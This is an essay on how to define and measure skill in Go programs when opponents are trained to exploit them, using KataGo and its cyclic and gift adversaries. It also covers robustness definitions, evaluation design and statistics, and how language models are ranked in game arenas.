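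The rule can also classify a fair win as exploitation. The gift adversary usually beats the December 2023 network at 512 visits. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, it won no games against the June 2022 network, even when that network searched only four positions per move. The December network is stronger than the June network and needs about half as much search to surpass the best humans. So December beats June, June beats the gift adversary, and the gift adversary beats December. If the gift adversary may serve as the baseline, the December network's wins over the June network count as exploitation, even though it wins by playing better Go.

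The June network probably has the weakness too. KataGo's developer examined older networks and found that they also misjudged positions from the gift adversary's games. He thinks it more likely that the adversary had specialised in leading the December network into those positions. The rule can't account for this because it uses only the results.

An obvious fix is to exclude any baseline trained to beat one of the two players. This excludes the gift adversary, but the verdict can still depend on which ordinary player is used as the baseline. The small early KataGo network that mostly withstood the cyclic attack forms a cycle with KataGo and the adversary. A much stronger network, from about a quarter of the way through training, lost to the adversary as KataGo did. If that network had been the only baseline, the adversary would have looked like the best player of the three.

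The rule also applies only when A usually wins, so it doesn't cover the adversary's few wins against ELF OpenGo.

### Errors an ordinary player would avoid

Tom Tseng and colleagues give three definitions of robustness in an appendix to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* Each could also serve as a standard for being good at the game.

The first definition is human-robustness. A system is human-robust in an environment if even an all-knowing observer could not substantially improve the outcome by choosing when to let a human of ordinary skill make some of the system's decisions. An improvement counts only if the human would achieve it consistently and on purpose, without hindsight. In Go, the environment is the set of opponents the system might face, and the outcome is a win or a loss.

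In the game that Pelrine annotated, KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189. The observer, who knows this, would ask a human to take over shortly before then, without telling the human what to play. The human would see that the ring was running out of liberties and save it, and KataGo could then go on to win.

This division of labour avoids two problems. If the human had to choose when to intervene, they would need either to foresee the program's failures, which is unrealistic, or to play better than it throughout the game, and by that standard no program that usually outplays people could ever fail. If the human could study the finished game first, they would know when to intervene but might also know which moves had turned out badly, so their choices would no longer show just ordinary skill.

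The phrase "ordinary skill" comes from patent law, where it refers to someone who has the normal knowledge of a field but is not a genius. Tseng and colleagues allow for other standards, such as an amateur, a professional or a world champion. The choice of standard can change whether a program passes. KataGo might well pass if the human had just learned the rules, because such a person could not reliably save a ring. A program measured against a professional would have to avoid many more kinds of error.

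The improvement must be intentional because people sometimes do the right thing for no good reason. For example, beginners' needless defensive moves can happen to remove stones that an attacker was going to use. Beginners lose this accidental protection when they learn that the moves are unnecessary.

The definition also has to name an environment, because no program could pass in every one. Tseng and colleagues imagine an opponent that plays far better than S but resigns as soon as it detects a human at the board. A human who takes over from S will always win, however badly they play, so S fails even if it plays well. Like the hybrid, this opponent plays differently depending on whom it detects at the board.

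Tseng and colleagues therefore restrict the environment to opponents that someone could train with a reasonable amount of computation and that have access to the program's network during training and play. None of the networks they tested meets this standard. An amateur could defend against the attacks almost every time. In one attack, the adversary leaves many of its own stones one move from capture and then threatens to cut KataGo's ring. KataGo connects, which fills one of the ring's last liberties, and loses the whole ring. Capturing almost any of the loose stones would have saved it.

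If the environment contained only people playing ordinary Go, KataGo would probably pass, because it wins those games. The adversary seems to fail even in an environment that contains only KataGo. Pelrine found games the adversary lost in which it could have captured the ring at once but let it escape. An ordinary player would have captured it.

It is less clear how the definition applies to people. A strong amateur who is tired may overlook a capture that any club player would see. If the observer can foresee this single lapse and hand the game to a human substitute just before it, every human fails. If the observer has to compare the substitute with the amateur's usual play from that position, occasional lapses hardly matter and the amateur may pass. KataGo fails on either reading because it makes the same mistake in game after game.

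A program can meet this definition without being very strong. One that always played like an amateur would be human-robust by the amateur standard, yet it would lose to KataGo every time. The definition measures whether a player ever plays below a chosen level, not how far above that level it usually plays.

### The cost of training an opponent

Training-compute robustness measures how much computation it takes to produce an opponent that can beat a program. Let π be a Go policy that uses a fixed amount of computation per move. Its robustness at level *p* is

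the least computation needed to train an opponent that wins at least a share 1 − *p* of its games against π

where the opponent may use no more computation per move than π does. At *p* = 0.35, for instance, the opponent must win 65% of its games. The minimum covers a whole set of possible training methods, and nobody can try them all, so experiments give only upper bounds.

At level 0.5, the robustness of a program π can't exceed the resources used to train it, because anyone can repeat the original training to produce a copy, and a copy wins half its games against π. If attackers can copy the network's weights, they don't need to train anything, so every program's robustness at this level is zero.

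Tseng and colleagues assume only grey-box access, but an attacker who has this during a game could let the victim's network choose every move, which is as good as having a copy of it. Requiring the attacker to win clearly more than half its games is a safer way to exclude this, because no copy of the victim can do that.

Training KataGo on rings seems to have made it much harder to exploit, though more of that training may not have helped further. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary won 65% of its games against KataGo after 750 processor-days of training. Winning 65% against the December 2023 network took 4,476 processor-days, about six times as many. The May 2024 network had still more training on rings, but it lost 75% of its games to an adversary trained for only 3,671 processor-days.

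Tseng and colleagues doubt that the December network was the harder target. They suspect its attacker trained on a needlessly slow schedule and happened to settle on a narrow form of the attack that was difficult to improve. An upper bound of this kind therefore depends partly on the attacker's luck, even when it is expressed as a share of the victim's training compute.

The definition also doesn't distinguish exploiting a program from outplaying it. Wang and colleagues report that KataGo beat ELF OpenGo after 513 processor-days of training. ELF OpenGo's robustness at level 0.5 is therefore at most 513, lower than any figure above, but KataGo won by playing better Go. As training methods improve, the robustness of every older program will fall even though the programs haven't changed. Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call it an attack when a better player trained with less compute wins,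 so they looked for cycles.

### Whether more thinking corrects the mistake

A robust program should also be able to detect its errors when it has more time to compute. Tseng and colleagues define a program's inference-compute robustness against an opponent as the rate at which the program's win rate rises with more computation per move. The slowest rise over a set of opponents gives a single measure for the program.

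As a baseline for the rate, the team played the program against a copy of itself, keeping one copy's search fixed and gradually increasing the other's. If a program needs much more extra search to overcome an adversary than to overcome its own copy, something is stopping it from using the search effectively.

Wang and colleagues estimate that searching 50 times as many positions raised an older KataGo network's rating by about 834 Elo points, or roughly 150 for each doubling. The last column of the table lists KataGo's results against adversaries, roughly converted to the same scale.

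| Network | Opponent | Increase in visits | KataGo's wins | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original adversary | 4,096 to 10 million | 3% to 28% | about 40 points |
| December 2023 | Cyclic adversary | 4,096 to 65,536 | 35% to 73% | about 70 |
| May 2024 | Larger-ring adversary | 4,096 to 65,536 | 25% to 44% | about 35 |
| Hardened over nine rounds | Final adversary | 4,096 to 65,536 | 41% to 58% | about 30 |
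| Hardened over nine rounds | New adversary | 512 to 4,096 | 19% to 96% | about 270 |

In the first four rows, extra search helps KataGo less than half as much as it would against a copy of itself. Tseng and colleagues reached the same conclusion by plotting the curves, and found that none of their defended networks is strongly robust in this sense against the best adversaries. The last row shows that the definitions can conflict. With more search, the hardened network quickly overcomes this adversary, but the same adversary shows that the network is not human-robust and does not take much compute to beat at low search.

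If skill were defined as a rate of improvement, a program that played perfectly with no search would score zero, because it would gain nothing from thinking longer. A developer could also raise a program's score by making it play worse when it has little time. The comparison is useful for diagnosing a program already known to lose, but it doesn't measure how good the program is.

### The six cases compared

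The table applies each definition to the six players and lists their average strength and exploitability (out of 50 points). The programs under attack use 4,096 visits per move. An asterisk marks a verdict based on reasoning rather than published games or measurements.

| Player | Is its win over KataGo an exploit? | Average strength | Exploitability | Human-robust? | Known cost of beating it 65% of the time | Does more search correct its errors? |
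|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic adversary | Yes | Beginner | Near 50* | No* | Very low* | No |
| KataGo, June 2022 | – | Superhuman | At least 47 | No | 750 processor-days | Slowly* |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Yes, if the gift adversary is a baseline* | Superhuman, and higher | At least 15 | No | 4,476 processor-days | Slowly |
| Strong amateur with the exploit | Yes* | Strong amateur | Near 50* | Unclear* | No clear meaning* | Untested |
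| Novice with a recipe | Yes, if he wins* | Beginner* | Near 50* | No* | No clear meaning* | Untested |
| Hybrid | No* | At least KataGo's* | At least 47* | No* | 750 processor-days* | Slowly* |

The amount of training needed to beat a player is not clearly defined for people, because the opponent is limited to as much computation per move as the player uses, and nobody knows how much computation a person's thinking amounts to. The adversary takes very little training to beat, since weak programs can do it. The small early network that mostly withstood the adversary's attack had learned from about 0.2% as much data as KataGo.

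The hybrid has all of KataGo's weaknesses, since it plays KataGo's moves against everyone who might exploit them. The original adversary would beat the hybrid as easily as it beats KataGo. The hybrid can carry out the cyclic attack but can't defend against it, so a system can use an exploit without understanding the mistake behind it.

Only the average-strength column ranks the players roughly as most Go players would, and it does so by leaving out the weakness that made the case interesting. Human-robustness includes that weakness, but by that measure KataGo gets the same result as a novice, and an amateur whom KataGo would normally beat easily may get a better one.

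### Is skill relative, or only hard to define?

The rules of Go determine who wins each game but not which games matter, so most of these definitions depend on further choices. Measuring average strength requires a range of opponents, and searching for a cycle requires a list of permitted baselines. Human-robustness requires both a set of opponents and a human standard. The resources needed for an attack depend on the required win rate, the training methods and the attacker's access.

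Exploitability is the exception, since the rules alone determine it, but it puts nearly every imperfect Go player close to the maximum.

A better definition may be possible in a game where perfect play is known. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) studies programs that play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Elo ratings have no natural zero, since adding the same number to all of them leaves every predicted result unchanged. But a program called MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so the paper sets MoHex's rating to zero and rates the other programs relative to it.

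This gives the scale a fixed point, but perfect players can still differ. In a position that is lost against correct replies, every move is equally good in theory, so one perfect player might give up quietly while another sets traps that a weaker opponent often falls into. Both win whenever a win is available, but a learner would score better against the first. A player's measured distance from perfection therefore depends on which perfect player they are tested against.

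Another approach is to call one player better than another only if it dominates the other, meaning that it does at least as well against every possible opponent and better against at least one. The hybrid dominates KataGo, because it beats KataGo and matches its results against everyone else. But KataGo loses to the adversary that a novice beat, so under this standard we couldn't say that KataGo plays Go better than even that novice.

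That is too strict, because KataGo does better than the novice against any reasonable selection of opponents, and people can know this without agreeing on which selection to use. Speed is similar. Whether a sprinter or a marathon runner is faster depends on the distance, but both are faster than someone who can barely jog, even if that person is quicker up one particular staircase. Skill is relative in the sense that some comparisons have no answer until somebody names the opponents or the standard. Once they have, the answer depends on the players and not on anyone's opinion.

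How much skill depends on the opponent also varies from game to game. Czarnecki and colleagues observe that people hardly ever use rock-paper-scissors to measure strategic skill, at least when they know nothing about their opponents. Apart from predicting a particular person, there is little in the game to be good at. Bertrand and colleagues propose a way to calculate how transitive a game is from match results, whereas earlier discussions relied on expert impressions. But like a rating, their measure describes only the players in the sample.

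Very small boards are at the other extreme. KataGo's developer considers Go on an 8×8 board tentatively solved, because KataGo finds most of the best opening lines. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that neither the ring attack nor the gift attack worked on boards that small. The adversaries won some games there, but apparently by playing ordinary Go as Black with a favourable komi. A player who never loses a winning position on such a board is strong on average, has no exploitable weakness and makes no losing error that a human could correct. On the full board, KataGo is far enough from perfect play that it can meet some of these standards and fail others.

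## How to measure skill when opponents adapt

No single definition of skill covers everything people want to know about a player, but an evaluator can measure several things and report each one. KataGo's record before 2022 was accurate but misleading, because it included no opponents trained to beat KataGo. A record of games against only such adversaries would also mislead, by making KataGo look like a beginner. An evaluation therefore needs both ordinary opponents and adversaries, under conditions that others can repeat.

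### Setting up the test

The evaluator can first rate the system through games against ordinary players of known strength. The next step is to try attacks that worked on similar systems, which takes little work because those attacks are already trained. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that the final adversary from the nine-round contest, which had trained against the hardened networks, also won 36% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The gift adversary, however, won no games against the transformer, even when the transformer searched only four positions per move. Old attacks can reveal a weakness, but they may fail only because they suit a different system, so the evaluator also has to train a new attacker against the system under test.

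An evaluator can freeze the system during the test or let it keep learning. Freezing it makes the results repeatable, and suits a program that many people will download and run unchanged. But it is a harsher test than human players face, since they can learn from a defeat. Tseng's team suggest defences that update a program while adversaries are still trying to learn an exploit. For such a program, the evaluator should report how often it updates and how many games an attack wins before it stops working, because an average over the whole match would hide the change in results.

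An evaluator who compares two systems also has to give attackers the same access to both, whether to each network's weights, to its output on any position, or only to records of finished games.

An evaluation should also state how much search each side used. The adversaries normally used 600 visits per move, while some of their targets used 512, so they might have won by searching more. Tseng's team checked this by reducing three adversaries' search while keeping the targets at 512 visits. The adversaries still won 55% to 91% of their games with 64 visits, and 13% to 29% with no search.

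Even a minor setting can determine whether an attack works. One adversary trained against the hardened network begins by passing several times. When the adversary plays Black, the network could win at once by passing too, but one of KataGo's settings prevents this. With the setting off, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black, though the team thinks training would then have found another attack.

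The evaluator should also decide beforehand how to score unfinished games. While training the gift adversary, the team noticed that it was dragging games out to the 900-move limit, at which point the software scored the board as it stood. At one stage, 59% of games ended this way. The share fell to 22% when the team counted these games as losses, and to zero when they increased the penalty. Under the original scoring, the adversary could have learned to stall in positions it would otherwise have lost.

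### How many games to play

The original adversary won 36 of 50 games (72%) against KataGo at 10 million visits. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Tseng's team use for their results, gives a 95% interval of 57.5% to 83.8% for the true win rate. If the true rate were 57.5%, the adversary would win 36 or more of 50 games only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 83.8%, it would win 36 or fewer equally rarely. So 50 games are too few to tell whether the adversary wins 60% or 80% of the time. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points on either side would take about 860 games.

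At 1 million visits the adversary won 41 of 50 games, which gives an interval of 68.6% to 91.4%. The two intervals overlap so much that we can't tell from these games whether the tenfold increase in search helped KataGo. The fall from the adversary's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits, measured over 1,000 games, is too large to be chance.

These calculations assume that the games are independent. Two programs that always choose the same moves would repeat the same game 50 times, so the evaluator has to vary the openings or add randomness to the moves.

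The final test also needs new games that weren't used to choose the attacker. Suppose an evaluator saves 20 versions of an attacker during training and tests each over 50 games. If every version has a true win rate of 50%, the version with the best score will still win about 63% of its test games on average. The evaluator can avoid this error by testing the chosen version on new games.

### Attacking every system equally hard

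A 95% interval for an adversary's win rate accounts for chance in the games played, but not for the possibility that another adversary would do better. The gift adversary lost 200 straight games to the May 2024 network, so the interval for its true win rate runs from 0 to 1.8%. An adversary that used a larger ring, however, beat the same network in most of its games.

Evaluators should therefore use the same attack method and the same amount of computation on each system. If they use 2,000 processor-days to attack one program and 200 to attack another, the second may look safer only because they tried less hard to beat it.

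The nine-round contest shows how easily a weak adversary could make a network seem unusually robust. In rounds five, six and eight, the new adversaries did poorly against the networks they had trained to beat, once those networks used at least 16 visits. The adversary from round nine beat every network in the series, including those three, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng's team suspect that the earlier adversaries had got stuck on poor versions of the attack. Those from rounds six and eight had also trained for only about 300 processor-days in their own rounds, compared with about 1,000 for the last.

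Equal attack budgets don't remove luck, because an attacker can improve suddenly after a few hundred processor-days of little progress, as the original adversary did. Another adversary, which started from a copy of KataGo's network, made no progress in 50 million training steps, so an evaluator who tried only that starting point would have found no weakness.

A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, but an evaluator can strengthen the evidence somewhat by running several attacks from different starting points and reporting them all.

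The evaluator also has to choose whether to report an attack's compute as a total or as a percentage of the compute used to train its target. The attack on the transformer had by far the highest percentage, at 467%, but it took 2,632 processor-days, fewer than the 4,476 for the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network. The transformer looks robust on the relative measure mainly because it had so little training. The total is therefore better for comparing how much compute attackers would need.

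### A curve instead of a single rating

The evaluator can test attackers developed with different amounts of resources and draw a curve of win rate against the resources used. The table gives points on two such curves, one for the original KataGo network and one for the hardened network, with both networks using 4,096 visits per move.

| Processor-days spent on the attacker | Wins against the original network | Wins against the hardened network |
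|---|---|---|
| 750 | 65% | – |
| 1,401 | – | 4% |
| 2,223 | 97% | – |
| 2,434 | – | 5% |
| 7,337 | – | 59% |

The original network is rated 107 points higher than the hardened one. But an attacker using a little over 2,000 processor-days of computation could win nearly every game against the original, while a similar amount of computation led to only about one win in 20 against the hardened network. Someone choosing between the two by rating alone would not know this.

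The curve should give the best known result for each amount of compute, so new attacks can only raise it. The curve for the hardened network may well rise, because the 7,337 processor-days include those used for the adversaries from all nine rounds, and a more direct attack might succeed with much less compute.

Evaluators need a separate curve for each amount of search the target uses. At 256 visits, an attacker won more than 60% of its games against the hardened network after only 500 processor-days. Reaching a similar result at 1,024 visits took just over four times as much compute.

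### How researchers rank language models in games

Recent rankings of language models mostly measure ordinary strength. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranking system of Kaggle's Game Arena, where language models play one another. It covers 39 models from four companies in ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and word association. Each version of a model stays fixed, and if the software that connects it to the games changes, it counts as a new entry.

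Playing every scheduled pair the maximum number of times would have taken 384,200 games. The arena played 147,015 by concentrating on pairs whose order was still in doubt. It repeatedly fits ratings to the results and calculates its confidence *q* that the higher-rated model in a pair is really better. A pair keeps its full allowance of games while *q* is at most 0.95. Above that, it keeps the fraction

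1 − ((q − 0.95) / 0.05)³

An allowance of 100 games therefore falls to 78 at 98% confidence and to 48 at 99%. Plomecka and colleagues checked the method on the results of a complete chess tournament between 18 models. Using 1,462 of the 6,120 games, it always found the same top five as the full tournament. When the same number of games was spread evenly, the top five matched in only 54.5% of trials.

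This method saves money but could hide an adversary. Pairs more than 500 rating points apart played only 15.5% of their maximum, or about six games out of 40. Suppose a program like KataGo's adversary entered, beating the leader and losing to everyone else. Its rating would be very low, so the arena might treat the order as settled and stop scheduling its games against the leader, the only match that contradicted that order. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their overall ranking assumes each player has a single strength, with no cycles in who beats whom. The arena could reduce the risk by scheduling extra games whenever a pair's results differ sharply from what the ratings predict.

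The overall ranking weights the ten games equally. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, 63 ahead of the next model, and the last model has 78. Plomecka and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Kaggle, also give each model a skill profile. Fifteen researchers rated how much each game demands six abilities, such as planning, spatial reasoning and judging what others think. A model's profile combines these ratings with its results.

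In an early version of the ranking, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost level, at 247 and 243 points. But Opus did better in games that demand planning and spatial reasoning, while Sol won their poker match by 118 to 82. This kind of profile is more informative than a single score, though it depends on what the researchers think each game demands. A model that won a planning game by exploiting its opponents would still get credit for planning.

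*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) found that rankings can reverse between types of game. It tested ten language models, most of them small, in 22 social games. The models played one another in every role, but never themselves. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, came last overall but first in three games. In bluffing games, Gemma3-4B came third and the much larger Gemma3-27B came last.

Rankings also changed with a player's role within a single game. In *Resistance*, most players try to form teams without letting in hidden spies. GPT-5-mini was the best model on the majority side, with a rating of 1296, but only average as a spy, at 1076. Opponents met only six times in most games, so small differences in these rankings mean little.

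Researchers also disagree about how to combine results from different games. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* compares ranking methods by how quickly they approach a correct ranking. In each round, a method chooses a task and two players, receives their scores and updates its ranking. Some methods use voting rules and treat each task as a voter that ranks the players. Others use Nash averaging, with tasks in place of opponents.

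The test used scores from eight players, none of them language models, on 57 Atari games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in the top three places was 0.019 for Soft Condorcet Optimization (a method based on voting), 0.033 for Elo, and 0.241 for a version of Nash averaging.

These results depend partly on what counts as correct. The Atari data has no independent correct ranking, so the paper used the ranking that disagrees least, on average, with the rankings from the 57 games. This choice favours Soft Condorcet Optimization, which minimises a similar kind of disagreement. Nash averaging concentrates on the hardest tasks, so it does badly when the standard is typical performance.

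None of these rankings includes an opponent trained to exploit the systems it ranks. In a study by He and colleagues, models reflected on games against themselves and wrote strategy playbooks, with mixed results, but the aim was to improve their general play. Milec and colleagues come closer to a worst-case test by reporting exact exploitability figures for small card and dice games, but they test game-playing programs, not language models.

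Cost is one obstacle. Game Arena spent about $1.44 million on its 147,015 games, or about $10 each. At that price, a million games, roughly the number KataGo's adversary learned from, would cost some $10 million. A cheaper test would have a person or another language model study a target's past games and write a playbook for beating it.

### A one-page report on KataGo

Researchers have published enough results on KataGo's June 2022 network to fill in a short report. The last column shows which view of skill each line is relevant to.

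| Line | Result | View served |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Frozen network; attacker can query it and uses 600 visits per move | All four |
| Ordinary strength | Rating of about 5,120 at 4,096 visits; best human on record 3,877 | Second: strength against a range of opponents |
| Result against the cyclic adversary | Lost 973 of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits (95% interval for the loss rate: 96.1% to 98.2%) | First: winning |
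| Cheapest known attack | 750 processor-days to win 65% of games at 4,096 visits, or 3.5% of the network's training compute | Third: being hard to beat |
| Effect of more search | Loses 97% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at 1 million and 72% at 10 million; the last two figures come from 50 games each | Third and fourth |
| Could a human have avoided the losing error? | Yes. An amateur could capture the group inside the ring before losing the ring | Fourth: understanding |
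| Failed attacks | Simple strategies written by hand; an adversary that started from KataGo's own network | Third |

Someone who wants to analyse ordinary games needs little more than the rating. A prize sponsor should look first at the least effort needed for a successful attack, though that figure includes only the effort of discovering the attack.

Testing the system with more search shows how much extra thinking time would protect it, and helps to distinguish an oversight from a gap in understanding. A person has to examine the games to judge whether a human would make the same mistakes, since win rates alone can't distinguish a subtle mistake from one that an amateur would avoid.

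A report on the December 2023 network would need more than one entry for the attack that takes the least compute, because the gift attack takes little but works only against short searches. At 65,536 visits, the larger-ring adversary has the best published result. It wins 35% of its games, and training it took about 11% as much compute as training the network.

Each report should also carry a date and list the attacks tried so far. A report on the June 2022 network written in the month it was released would have listed none, because nobody had yet trained an adversary against it.
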